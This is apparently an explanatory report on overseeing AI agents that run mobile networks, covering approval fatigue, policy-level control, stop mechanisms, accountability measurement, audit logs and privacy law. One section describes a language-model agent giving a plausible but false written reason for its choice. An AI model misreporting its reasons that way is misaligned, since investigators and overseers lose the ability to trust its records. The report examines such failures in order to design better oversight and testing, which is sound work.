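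In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey of software practitioners, 47.7% believed that they read permission requests carefully. The sample wasn't representative, and self-reports may overstate how carefully people review requests. Users of Claude Code, the product in Anthropic's experiment, approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

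Many users eventually stop approving individual actions. New users of Claude Code let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Wu and colleagues cite the finding that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. These users have in effect moved from approving each action (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (being "on the loop").

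None of these people were running a telephone network. Network engineers have specialist training and may take dangerous commands more seriously, but they also work nights and deal with long streams of similar alarms. Without testing its own reviewers, an operator shouldn't assume they would catch 13.6% of dangerous actions, or 90%.

### Is it enough to set policy and handle exceptions?

Soldani (2026), in *Operator-Controlled 6G*, argues that AI agents should run networks "without per-action human approval" while people handle policy and exceptions. His main reason is that a 6G network will produce more data and configuration decisions than any team can process. He works for Rakuten Mobile and draws on its experience, so he isn't a neutral observer, but the number of decisions relative to available staff supports his argument.

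The opposing view is that people who set policy from a distance can't foresee the cases that matter. The manager who chose proportional fairness didn't anticipate a volunteer organising rescue boats, and whoever set the 10-kilowatt-hour penalty didn't intend to cut off 500 homes. Albrecht and colleagues argue that nobody can fairly take responsibility for an ethically serious decision that no person helped make.

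Supporters of policy-level oversight can reply that the person on duty doesn't foresee these cases either. Most of Anthropic's testers missed a dangerous command they were shown. An operator also can't test in advance what a tired engineer will decide at one in the morning, but it can run a policy against last year's traffic and find the 500 homes before anyone loses service.

That reply is weakest on exceptions, because the system can escalate a case only if it recognises the case as exceptional, and the phone in the basement produces no alarm. A reviewer who knew the street and saw the plan beforehand might have asked about basements, though probably not on the 90th approval of her shift.

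Yan compared standing rules with individual approvals in an experiment. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group was asked to approve each action, another saw only the actions that an automated reviewer forwarded, and a third wrote four standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action.

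| Group | Unrequested actions blocked | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| Automated review first | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Own standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 |

Participants with standing rules blocked the least. They blocked significantly less than those who had to approve everything, but their difference from the automated-review group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups reported a high degree of control, so feeling in control was a poor guide to how much participants blocked.

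This result is better evidence against vague oversight policies than against firm ones. The participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make those decisions at the time of the action. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, while the "never" rules blocked all 31 actions they covered. The study was also a short simulation with no real consequences, and an operator's policy team would spend more than a minute or two on its rules.

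*Secure Agentic AI and Multimodal Intelligence in 6G Communication Systems* (2026) still lists the balance between human oversight and efficiency as an open question, but part of the answer seems fairly clear. Nobody can approve decisions that take milliseconds, so people can oversee them only by setting policy. Decisions that could remove a village's last signal are much rarer and can usually wait ten minutes, so the number of decisions a network makes doesn't justify leaving people out of these. Neither policy nor human approval helps with harms that no one measures, which need better data.

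### Designs that make supervision easier

Operators can focus their reviewers' limited time where mistakes would matter most. They could select cases using a criticality score like Sharma's, or a simple rule that escalates any change to a cell whose neighbours may not cover the same ground. Selecting by the software's confidence would be riskier, because a model with a faulty coverage map can be highly confident in a wrong decision. Developers had similar priorities in the survey by Wu and colleagues, where 65% wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when instructions were ambiguous.

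The size of each decision matters too. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its requests for individual permissions. People may reject plans because they dislike the approach, not because they see a danger, so the gap doesn't directly measure attention. But it suggests that an engineer would engage more with one plan for the night, shown on a map with the homes that depend on each cell, than with hundreds of separate commands. Bilal and colleagues separate permission to propose a change from permission to carry it out, so an agent could prepare such a plan without being able to start it.

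The operator can test whether the reviews work by occasionally inserting a dangerous request that looks real but can't reach the network, much as Anthropic did, and recording whether the reviewer stops it. Twenty such tests are too few to judge one engineer. If she catches ten, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, so pooling the results for a whole team makes more sense. The tests might also keep reviewers more alert by making dangerous requests less rare, but an engineer who has seen many tests may dismiss a real emergency as another one.

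Engineers can rehearse taking over from the application to counter the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. Once a month, they could choose by hand which cells should sleep for a night, compare their plan with the application's, and practise waking every cell with the application switched off. Bainbridge's argument supports regular practice but doesn't establish how much is enough.

Before the storm, the operator also has to choose a default for each request in case no one answers. If cells like A stay on, a thousand unanswered requests to switch them off would cost about €200 a night at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the system instead went ahead after ten minutes of silence, the engineer's oversight would be nominal, because ignoring a request would have the same effect as approving it. Some actions have no harmless default. When the software asks to restart a faulty mast, waiting may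 leave a village without service, and when two valleys share one generator, doing nothing also favours one of them.

Finally, people need a way to stop the agents without stopping the network. In the design by Soldani and colleagues, if the layer that connects agents to the network fails, new agent actions halt while the established network functions keep running under their own controls. An emergency measure withdraws the agent's identity and returns control to the standard procedures. They present these as requirements that still need fault tests, and warn that disabling an agent doesn't undo what it has already changed. For example, if an engineer stops the energy-saving application, the cells it put to sleep stay asleep. The stop control should therefore also wake them, a few at a time, and the engineer on duty should be allowed to use it without first phoning a manager.

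## Measuring who is accountable for an automated decision

Waking the cells restores service, but too late for anyone whose emergency call has already failed. Suppose the energy-saving application switched off cell A, and a man in a basement lost his only signal and couldn't call an ambulance. One company wrote the application, another built the radio, and the operator ran both. "Who is responsible?" could then mean any of four questions, and each can have a different answer.

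| Question | What settles it | Possible answer for the failed call |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what caused it? | Whether the call would have gone through otherwise | The switch-off command, and the coverage map that left out the basement |
| Who is to blame? | Whether a person did something wrong that they could have avoided | A planner who knew about the gap in the map and told nobody, or possibly no one |
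| Who is liable? | What the law or a contract says about who pays | The operator, which might recover the money from a supplier |
| Who has to explain it? | Who owes the caller an account of what happened | The manager in charge of the energy-saving policy |

Software can cause harm, but it can't deserve blame or pay compensation. A company can be liable without having done anything wrong if its contract covers every failure. The manager owes the caller an explanation even if nobody could have known about the basement. Measurement helps most in establishing cause, because blame, liability and the duty to explain also depend on what people knew, promised and had the authority to do.

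### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can leave the question of blame without an answer. With one premise that later writers spell out, the argument runs:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. A learning machine changes its behaviour with experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict it, even in principle.
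3. The machine can't bear responsibility itself.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do.

Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or live with a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who supports the third premise by pointing out that nobody can punish a machine.

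The second premise is less convincing for network applications whose models stay the same between updates, because the operator can test each version before using it. It is more convincing for agents that keep learning on the live network, or for agents from several suppliers whose changes interact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents the argument in terms of degree, with people becoming less responsible as they become less able to control a technology or intervene in what it does.

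The first premise is too strict if it requires people to predict each decision. An operator can't predict which home will lose its signal tonight, but it can work out in advance that the energy-saving policy described earlier would cut off about 500 homes. We can blame a manager who knowingly approved that policy, just as we can blame a haulage company for a crash if it sent out lorries with worn tyres. The gap then covers only harms of a kind that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

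Another reply is that whoever deploys the system can accept responsibility in advance. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) propose that a person of high standing accept "blank check" responsibility for what autonomous military robots do, even if only this agreement connects the person to the harm. They describe this as an exchange in which the person gives up some freedom for the prestige of an office. In a telecom company, the network director might sign an agreement, before the energy-saving application goes live, to answer for every cell it switches off.

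Sparrow had already raised the main objection in 2007, that an officer would sometimes be entirely responsible for actions they couldn't control. This is a serious problem for blame but a smaller one for liability and explanation. The director can promise to pay compensation, much as an insurer pays for a fire it didn't start, but signing can't make her guilty of a mistake she didn't make. She could still be at fault for signing without asking to see the tests.

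The signer's seniority matters too. If the night-duty engineer had to sign instead, she would bear the consequences of a policy she has no power to change. The promise is also worth little if the signer can easily afford to break it. According to The Irish Times (2023), Matthias thinks closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

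### An audit system for three management agents

A director who has accepted responsibility still needs to know which software caused a fault, especially if she wants a supplier to share the cost. In *Closing the Responsibility Gap in AI-based Network Management*, Figetakis and Refaey (2025) built an audit system that tries to infer which software was at fault from changes in the network, though they tested it only in simulation.

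Their simulated network has eight elements, which are software functions in the core network. Agent 1 controls two of them, agent 2 controls four and agent 3 controls two. Each element has some computing resources and an influence value of 1 or 2, which represents how strongly it affects users. The first audit model learns by repeating these steps:

1. The simulation picks an agent at random and raises or lowers the resources under its control.
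2. It multiplies each element's resources by its influence value.
3. The audit model receives the results, along with the identity of the agent from the previous round, and guesses which agent acted this time.
4. It gains a point for a correct guess and loses one for a wrong guess.

Figetakis and Refaey tried six learning algorithms with their default settings. Over 100 tests, the best three were Trust Region Policy Optimization, which identified the right agent 96% of the time, Quantile Regression Deep Q Network (93%) and Advantage Actor-Critic (89%). Random guessing would be right about a third of the time, so the models clearly learned something, but 100 tests are too few to rank the three with much confidence.

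A second model, a small neural network, uses the numbers for the eight elements to class the network's condition as poor, average or good, and was right 83% of the time. The researchers treat the model's weights as a measure of each element's importance and add them up for each agent, which gives responsibility shares of 33.9% for agent 1, 34.3% for agent 2 and 31.8% for agent 3. The 83% figure doesn't measure the accuracy of these shares.

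Figetakis and Refaey calculated the shares using the known list of which agent controls which element, because the first model's guesses could have introduced mistakes. But an operator with that list and a reliable command log could usually look up who made a change. The first model would be more useful if a supplier kept its logs private or if several agents could change the same element. The simulation does not cover the second case because each element belongs to one agent.

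The influence values also stay fixed throughout the simulation. In a real network, cell A's influence would rise from very little to a great deal when cell B, which covers the same streets, is out for repairs. The three shares came out almost equal even though agent 2 controlled half the elements, and the paper has no independently known answer to compare them with. The shares also describe the weights of a model trained on many rounds, so they can't show who caused a particular failed call.

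An accurate measure of each agent's influence still wouldn't measure its blame. The percentages could still be the same if agent 2 had made only changes that an engineer ordered, while agent 1 had ignored one of the operator's limits.

In a 2026 follow-up, Figetakis and Refaey (now publishing as Hussein) report that their audit mechanism traced 99% of simulated service violations to the AI system responsible. The violations were wrong or low-confidence classifications of synthetic data points, and each log entry already included the names of the agent and its supplier. The researchers evaluated the models separately, so the result is weak evidence about harms that several agents cause together.

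### Dividing a joint harm with the Shapley value

Suppose agent A switches off cell A, and agent B, from another supplier, lowers the power of cell B. Agent A's change alone would cut off 40 users whom only cell A can reach. Agent B's change alone would cut off nobody, because cell A would still cover the people at the edge of cell B. Together, the two changes cut off 100 users.

One way to measure an agent's effect is to estimate what would have happened without it. Without agent A's change, all 100 users would have kept their service, and without agent B's change, 60 would have. This method attributes 100 lost connections to A and 60 to B, a total of 160, although only 100 users were cut off.

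The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, avoids this double counting. It considers every order in which the agents could have acted and averages what each one adds:

| Order | Users cut off by A's step | Users cut off by B's step |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 40 | 60 |
| B, then A | 100 | 0 |
| **Average** | **70** | **30** |

For n agents, let v(S) be the number of users cut off if only the agents in group S act. Agent i's share is:

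φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S that doesn't include agent i, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the agents in S act before agent i, and the second is the number of users that agent i's change adds. For agent A, this gives ½ × (40 − 0) + ½ × (100 − 0) = 70.

The operator observes only the 100. The 40 and the zero are for scenarios that never happened, so the operator has to estimate them, perhaps with a digital twin. If the twin left out 20 basement phones and put agent A's effect alone at 20 users instead of 40, the shares would change to 60 and 40. Each additional agent also doubles the number of combinations, so ten agents would require 1,024 scenarios.

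The result also depends on what counts as an agent. If agent B's supplier split its software into two programs that both had to act before the power fell, each program would get 20, and the supplier's total would rise from 30 to 40. The manager who approved the changes and the company that drew the coverage map get no share unless somebody adds them to the calculation.

The Shapley value also does not reflect what each agent could have known. If agent B lowered cell B's power at half past midnight, and agent A had that information when it switched off cell A at one o'clock, most of the fault probably lies in agent A's design. If the operator had never given agent A access to the other supplier's settings, the operator bears more of the fault. The Shapley value splits responsibility 70 to 30 in both cases. It also gives an interrupted video the same weight as a failed emergency call.

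Two suppliers could reasonably start from these shares when dividing a bill. To work out who was at fault, an investigator needs to know what information was available at the time, which rules applied and who approved the changes.

### What a decision record should contain

Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, asks how much autonomy operators can safely give an agent if they can't prove what it did, why it did it or whether it stayed within its limits. An ordinary command log answers only the first part. A more useful record of the decision to switch off cell A might look like this:

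| Field | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Loads of 4% and 15%, the forecast until five o'clock, and the date of the coverage map | Shows what the application could have known |
| Model version | Version number and settings of the forecasting model | Lets an engineer run the decision again |
| Active limits | Cell B below 50%; no area without emergency coverage | Shows which rules applied that night |
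| Rejected options | Leave cell A on; use a lighter sleep mode | Shows whether a safer choice was available, and what it would have cost |
| Checks | Coverage check passed; no second validator available | Separates a failed check from one that never ran |
| Approver | The manager who approved the policy, with the date, and anyone who approved this action | Connects the decision to a person |
| Result | Time of the command, load on cell B afterwards, number of phones that disappeared | Lets the operator compare the outcome with the forecast |

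Figetakis and Hussein's log stores the agent's inputs, its action, the state of the network, any service violation, the model's error, and the identities of the agent and supplier. It has no fields for the active limits, rejected options, checks or approver. An investigator could use it to identify the agent that acted, but not who approved the action.

An operator can keep full records for the slower control loops. A million decisions a day at 10 kilobytes each take up 10 gigabytes. But a base station that divides its airtime a thousand times a second makes 86.4 million decisions a day, and even one-kilobyte records from 10,000 cells would fill 864 terabytes daily. For those decisions, it makes more sense to record each change to the sharing rule, along with summaries of who got how much capacity. Detailed logs can also reveal where customers were, so keeping them is a privacy risk, though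 the law sometimes requires it.

### Detecting changes to the log

An operator or supplier might want to edit an embarrassing record. Engineers can make such edits detectable with a hash, a short code that software calculates from a piece of data. Changing a single digit in the data produces a different hash, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to create other data with the same one. Each new record gets a hash that also depends on the one before it:

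hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function, and hₙ₋₁ is the previous record's hash. If someone changes record 500 from "coverage check missing" to "coverage check passed", the stored hash no longer matches the record. An insider who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash from record 500 onwards, so the operator should also send the latest hash to an outside auditor, perhaps every hour. The auditor could then detect a change to any record except those added since the last delivery.

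This protects only what the system has recorded. If the coverage map was wrong, the log will preserve the wrong map. The system may also have failed to write a record, although comparing the log with the radio's own list of commands would reveal some omissions.

### Why a model's explanation may be wrong

A language-model agent can add a written reason to each record, but investigators shouldn't assume that this reason describes what caused the choice. The model generates the explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation can be plausible but false. For example, the stated reason for picking cell A might be that it had the lowest load, when the agent actually tends to pick the first suitable cell on its list.

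An engineer could test this by rerunning the decision many times with the same loads and the list in reverse order. If the agent now usually picks a different cell and still gives low load as the reason, its explanation was wrong. The test requires the original inputs and model version, but that version may no longer be available if the operator rents the model from a cloud provider.

Tools for explaining smaller models have a related weakness. SHAP uses the Shapley value to divide a model's output among its inputs, while LIME fits a simpler model around a single decision. Figetakis and Hussein argue that both relate inputs to outputs without showing who contributed to a failure. For example, SHAP might correctly attribute the decision to switch off cell A mostly to low load, but it wouldn't show that the basement was missing from the map.

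### Four measures and how they can mislead

With good records, an operator can measure whether its oversight works. None of these measures is reliable alone:

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Share of reviewed actions that people refuse, stop or reverse | A low rate can mean good software or inattentive reviewers |
| Time to intervene | Time from the start of the harm until a person restores a safe state | Starting the clock at the alarm hides slow detection |
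| Missed escalations | Share of the actions needing review that the system didn't refer to a person | Harms that nobody notices are missing from the count |
| Reconstructable share | Share of sampled actions that an outsider can explain from the logs alone, including what permitted them and who approved them | Many routine actions can hide missing records of outages |

Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. One refuses only the ten dangerous requests, while the other refuses only ten harmless ones. Both have an override rate of 1%, but planted test requests would reveal the difference between them.

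In the earlier example, service was out for 21 minutes, but the time to intervene would be only six minutes if measured from when the engineer received the report. An average time to intervene also covers only the cases where someone intervened, so the operator should separately report how often nobody did.

Missed escalations are the hardest to measure because someone has to look for them among the actions that nobody reviewed. If an auditor checks 1,000 of these actions at random and finds no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 0.3%. At a million such actions a day, up to 3,000 would be harmful. The auditor would probably learn more by starting with failed emergency calls, complaints and phones that disappeared from the network, then tracing them back to earlier decisions.

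The reconstructable share can be high even when the most important records are missing. An operator might be able to reconstruct 990 of 1,000 sampled actions, and the other ten could all date from the night a storm cut power to the logging server. Operators should therefore report this share separately for serious incidents.

Records may also be scattered across departments. RCR Wireless' *Five insights from GSMA Intelligence's new report on AI-era assurance* (2026) reports a survey in which 82% of operators said they could link data from the radio and core networks. But only 41% had a data system that covered the whole network, and at another 38%, separate teams still collected and managed their own data. GSMA Intelligence produced the survey with Radcom, which sells network monitoring software. The figures suggest that an investigator tracing a failed call may often have to combine logs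 that were not designed to work together.

### How many operators can produce evidence

Working with IBM's Institute for Business Value, TM Forum (2026) surveyed 130 AI decision-makers, each at a different operator. Of these, 72% (about 94) considered their AI trustworthy, while 14% (about 18) could produce evidence for it.

Newman writes in *Why trust and assurance are key to AI success* that the 14% can produce "externally reviewable evidence", an important qualification that TM Forum's press release leaves out. An operator with thorough internal records that outsiders can't inspect might therefore fall outside the 14%. The survey also covered operators' AI in general, which can include customer service as well as network control.

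Newman, TM Forum's chief analyst, says the researchers had expected operators to be deploying AI faster than they could govern it, but found deployment and governance moving at roughly the same pace. He sees the problem as a gap between the written rules and the running systems. He argues that autonomous systems should generate evidence continuously, because statements from company auditors won't be enough.

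The organisations behind the survey have an interest in this conclusion. IBM sells AI governance software, and TM Forum is developing trust levels for operators' AI. The download page for TM Forum's full report, *Trust and assurance the key to scaling AI deployments*, says that an unnamed sponsor will receive readers' contact details. The panel for TM Forum's webinar about the results, *AI trust and AI assurance the keys to AI deployment at scale*, included employees of IBM and four other technology companies.

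The figures may still be right, but TM Forum's public summaries don't explain how it chose the operators or worded the questions. Even if the 130 operators were a random sample, the true share with reviewable evidence could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 21%. The 14% is also self-reported. A stronger test would be to pick 50 automated decisions at each operator, including some that went wrong, and see how many an outside investigator could reconstruct.

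## Privacy rights inside the decision loop

An investigator who wants to know why a call failed near cell A needs to know which phones were there that night. She can find out only if the operator has kept records of its customers' locations. The energy-saving application uses similar records to forecast demand. Both purposes are legitimate, but someone could also use the same records to find out who spent the night away from home.

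### What a network learns about people

A mobile network has to know roughly where each phone is in order to deliver calls to it. In 5G, a component of the core network called the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF) turns such records into statistics and predictions. The specification for it, ETSI's *TS 123 288 V18.5.0* (2024), covers much more than the load on each cell. With the operator's call records, the data fall into four groups:

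| Type of data | What the network can record or work out | What someone could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Coordinates, with the time and the positioning method | Home, workplace, a visit to a clinic |
| Movement | Speed, and when a phone enters or leaves an area | Daily routine, nights away |
| Contacts | Numbers called, and which phones are close together | Friends, a partner, a journalist's source |
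| Traffic patterns | When a phone communicates, how much, and whether this is unusual | Sleep and working hours |

The night-time loop needs very little personal data. It can compare the two cells using totals, such as the number of active connections, without identifying the phones' owners. The privacy risk grows when the operator keeps the individual records behind those totals in case they might improve a later forecast.

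### Why removing names is not enough

An operator might replace each customer's name with a random code before analysing the records. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) tested how much protection this gives, using fifteen months of records for 1.5 million people. The records gave each person's location to the nearest antenna and the time to the nearest hour. Four of these place-and-time points were enough to single out 95% of them.

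Suppose a colleague knows that you were at the office on Monday at nine, at the dentist's on Tuesday at three, and at two birthday parties. If only one coded record fits all four, the colleague has found yours and can look up everywhere else you went.

To name someone who is unique in a dataset, the colleague still needs those four facts, but they may be easy to get. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* cites a study in which the two antennas a person used most, probably those near home and work, could identify up to 35% of users if their addresses were known.

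*The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) found that two location points were enough to single out 69% of a million people in three months of records. Three points singled out 93% and four points 98%. Critics had argued that people would be harder to single out in a larger dataset, and one had estimated that only about 1% would be unique among some 20 million. The paper also applied that critic's method to a sample of 200,000 people. The method predicted that two points would single out 30% of the full million, less than half the measured share.

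Farzanehfar and colleagues' model estimates that four points would single out 93% of people in a country of 60 million. The model isn't exact. Its estimate for 20 million people is 99%, slightly above the 98% measured for one million, although the share should fall as a dataset grows. The researchers therefore also derived a lower bound, which assumes that people move independently of one another. It is 22% for four points and 87% for five. Even 22% is far above the 5% risk that the United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts.

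Making the times and places in location records less precise improves privacy only slowly, so an operator would have to make the records very vague before they protected anyone. Totals for a whole cell are safer, but they can still expose individuals when the cell has few users.

### How the 5G analytics function checks consent

The NWDAF mostly serves other parts of the network. 3GPP's *4.3 Nnwdaf_AnalyticsInfo Service* describes how they request its results, including those on congestion, movement and abnormal behaviour. If local policy or law requires consent, a request about everyone in an area goes through these steps:

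1. The NWDAF obtains a list of the subscribers in the area.
2. It looks up each subscriber's consent in the Unified Data Management system (UDM), the network's subscriber database. The entry states a purpose, such as analytics or model training, and whether the person agreed to it.
3. It removes everyone who hasn't agreed, and asks the UDM to report any later change for the others.
4. It collects data about the remaining subscribers and sends the result to whichever part of the network asked for it.

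Because of the condition at the start, an operator that relies on a legal basis other than consent may never run the check. The NWDAF also learns who is in the area before it knows whether they have consented. The component that coordinates data collection can skip its own check if the NWDAF indicates that it has already made one, so a mistake in the NWDAF would go unnoticed.

Under 3GPP's *V.2 Requirements*, a subscriber's consent lasts until she revokes it. The NWDAF then stops collecting her data, producing new analytics about her and retraining models on her data. *V.4 User consent revocation* requires network functions to stop processing the data they already have, but lets them delete it, quarantine it or keep it temporarily, depending on local policy and law. If a model was trained on a group's data, the NWDAF leaves her out of future training, but the consent clause doesn't require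 anyone to remove what the model has already learned from her data.

A subscriber who withdraws consent may need to ask separately for her old data to be erased. Ericsson notes that the right to erasure, unlike the withdrawal of consent, is meant to apply retroactively and also covers data the operator collected on grounds other than consent.

Consent also affects how well operators can detect gaps in coverage. Operators can ask phones to report signal strength, which saves sending engineers out to measure it, but 3GPP's *4.9 User consent handling in MDT for NG-RAN* makes the operator responsible for obtaining consent before it collects these reports from a particular subscriber's phone. If all three residents of a hamlet refuse, the coverage map may have no data there. The software should treat that blank as unknown coverage, because if it assumes nobody lives there, the residents could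 lose their signal for exercising their right to refuse.

### Turning rights into design requirements

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their data and sets rules for organisations that use it. For a closed loop, an engineer could translate five of these rights and duties as follows:

| Right or duty | What the system must do | Where it gets difficult |
|---|---|---|
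| Purpose limitation | Attach permitted uses to each dataset and refuse any others | "Analytics" could cover both saving energy and marketing |
| Minimisation | Give the loop totals for each cell unless it needs individual records | Some faults show up only in individual records |
| Access | Find and export what the operator holds about one subscriber | An index of everyone's data is itself a risk |
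| Erasure | Delete the data from copies and training sets as well as the main database | Models and tamper-evident logs are hard to edit |
| Objection | Exclude a subscriber from optional analytics without making her service worse | The right doesn't cover every legal basis |

The right of access can conflict with data minimisation. An operator that has deleted the link between a record and a person can't easily find the record when that person asks for it. The GDPR doesn't require an organisation to keep identities solely to answer such requests.

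The right to object applies mainly when the operator relies on its own "legitimate interests" instead of consent. If a subscriber objects, the operator must stop using her data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. It would have a strong case for counting her phone in the cell's current load, since it can't run the cell otherwise, but a much weaker one for keeping a year of her movements to improve a forecast.

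### When software blocks a customer

Suppose a customer organising volunteers after a flood makes 300 short calls in a day from one place. Criminals who resell calls illegally produce the same pattern, so fraud-detection software disconnects the customer's line within a minute of detecting it.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. Losing a phone line probably qualifies, because she may be unable to work or to receive her bank's security codes. The operator may still automate the decision if a contract with her makes that necessary, if a law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she must at least be able to get a person involved, give her side and contest the result. An operator could plausibly argue that the contract requires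 an immediate automated pause on suspicious calls, but it would be harder to argue that it requires a permanent disconnection that nobody reviews.

The operator can't avoid Article 22 by buying the fraud score from another company. In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use when deciding on loans, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, if an operator blocks nearly everyone whose fraud score exceeds 0.9, the supplier's score may already count as the decision. Adding an employee who approves every block wouldn't help much, because European regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

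Real review is feasible here because fraud cases are far rarer than radio decisions. If an operator has a million customers, 500 of them fraudulent, and its software catches 90% of the fraud but wrongly flags 0.1% of honest customers, it will flag 450 fraudsters and about 1,000 honest people. At five minutes each, reviewing a month's worth of such cases would take about 15 shifts. While customers wait for review, the operator could block only the expensive international calls that make the fraud profitable.

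Article 22 probably doesn't cover putting cell A to sleep, since that decision is about a radio and doesn't evaluate anyone. The article therefore gives the man in the basement no right to human review, although he may have lost more than the customer whose line was blocked.

### The ePrivacy rules on traffic and location

Operators in the EU must also follow the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which each country implements in its own law. The directive limits the use of traffic data, which is the data a network processes to carry a communication or bill for it. The operator must erase or anonymise this data once it is no longer needed to carry the communication. It may keep the data it needs for billing until the customer can no longer dispute the bill, and it needs consent to use traffic data for marketing or extra services.

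The directive has a separate rule for location data more precise than the network needs to carry the communication. The operator may use this data only in anonymous form, or with the customer's consent for as long as an extra service requires. The customer must be able to pause its use. Emergency services can receive a caller's location even without consent. National laws can require operators to keep some data for police or security purposes, within limits set by the courts.

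Reading cell A's current load is part of running the network, but storing a year of people's movements to train a forecast is much harder to justify without consent. The two mobility studies also make it hard to claim that coded traces are anonymous. It would be simpler to train the forecast on hourly totals for each cell and delete the individual records behind them.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

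The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament had to adopt its own position before negotiations could begin, and it had not done so when Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) was published on 24 November. With more than 1,000 amendments tabled in Parliament, Barczentewicz expects the talks to continue into 2027 (*Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse*). The existing rules apply in the meantime.

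One change affects data that uses codes in place of names. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the Council would keep the definition of personal data but add an Article 25a, under which the same records could be personal data for the operator but not for an independent recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the privacy group noyb sees this as narrowing the law in practice. The EU's data protection authorities objected to the Commission's earlier wording for a similar reason, according to National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026).

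Less might change for the supplier of an energy-saving application than either side suggests. A supplier that processes the data on the operator's behalf would still be handling personal data. An independent supplier would have to argue that it couldn't realistically identify anyone, which is hard to show if it holds detailed location traces and the people in them post their whereabouts online.

The other important change would make it easier to use personal data for AI. The Paypers, following noyb, describes a presumption that companies developing or using AI have an overriding legitimate interest in processing the data. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* more mildly describes the same change as a clarification of the legal bases, with safeguards. Even on noyb's reading, changing the GDPR alone wouldn't remove the ePrivacy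 limits on traffic data, because those are separate rules.

The Commission's original proposal also loosened Article 22, so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*, worries more generally that if companies have to document less, people will find violations harder to prove. The customer with the blocked line would have that problem if the operator no longer had to record how it decided.

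### What federated learning protects

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting everyone's records in one place. The 3GPP specification includes procedures for doing this among several NWDAFs. In the usual version, a coordinator sends the current model to each region, each region trains it on local data, and the coordinator averages the results:

w = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + … + (n_K/n) × w_K

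Here w₁ to w_K are the parameters of each region's version of the model, n₁ to n_K are the amounts of data in each region, and n is the total. The raw records stay in their regions, so an attacker who breaks into the coordinator finds no location histories there.

Nezami and colleagues write that federated learning "ensures privacy", but they don't test this claim, and it is too strong. In the simplest case, the model is a single number, such as the average traffic per phone at three in the morning. If a region has only one active phone at that hour, the number it sends is that phone's traffic. Larger models hide individuals better, but in 2019 Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed training images from the updates a model produced while training on them.

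Encryption can hide each region's update from the coordinator and show it only the sum. The finished model may still reveal something about the people whose data trained it. Engineers can limit this by adding noise, and differential privacy is a way to calculate how much they need.

### Differential privacy and the village cell

An algorithm M is differentially private if its results would be almost as likely without any one person's data. Formally, take any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in that one of them includes one extra person. For every set S of possible results:

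Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the privacy protection. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, so including one person's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. An outsider who sees the result therefore learns very little about whether that person's data was included.

For a count of users, the standard method adds random noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero. One person changes the count by at most 1, so the scale of the noise is 1/ε. Its standard deviation is √2/ε, or about 14 when ε is 0.1.

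| | City cell | Village cell |
|---|---|---|
| True number of users | 500 | 4 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 14 | 14 |
| Noise compared with the true count | 3% | 350% |
| Range that contains 95% of released counts | 470 to 530 | −26 to 34 |

The noise barely affects the city cell's count, but it is large relative to the village cell's. The village's released count will be zero or less about a third of the time, and an empty cell would show four or more users just as often.

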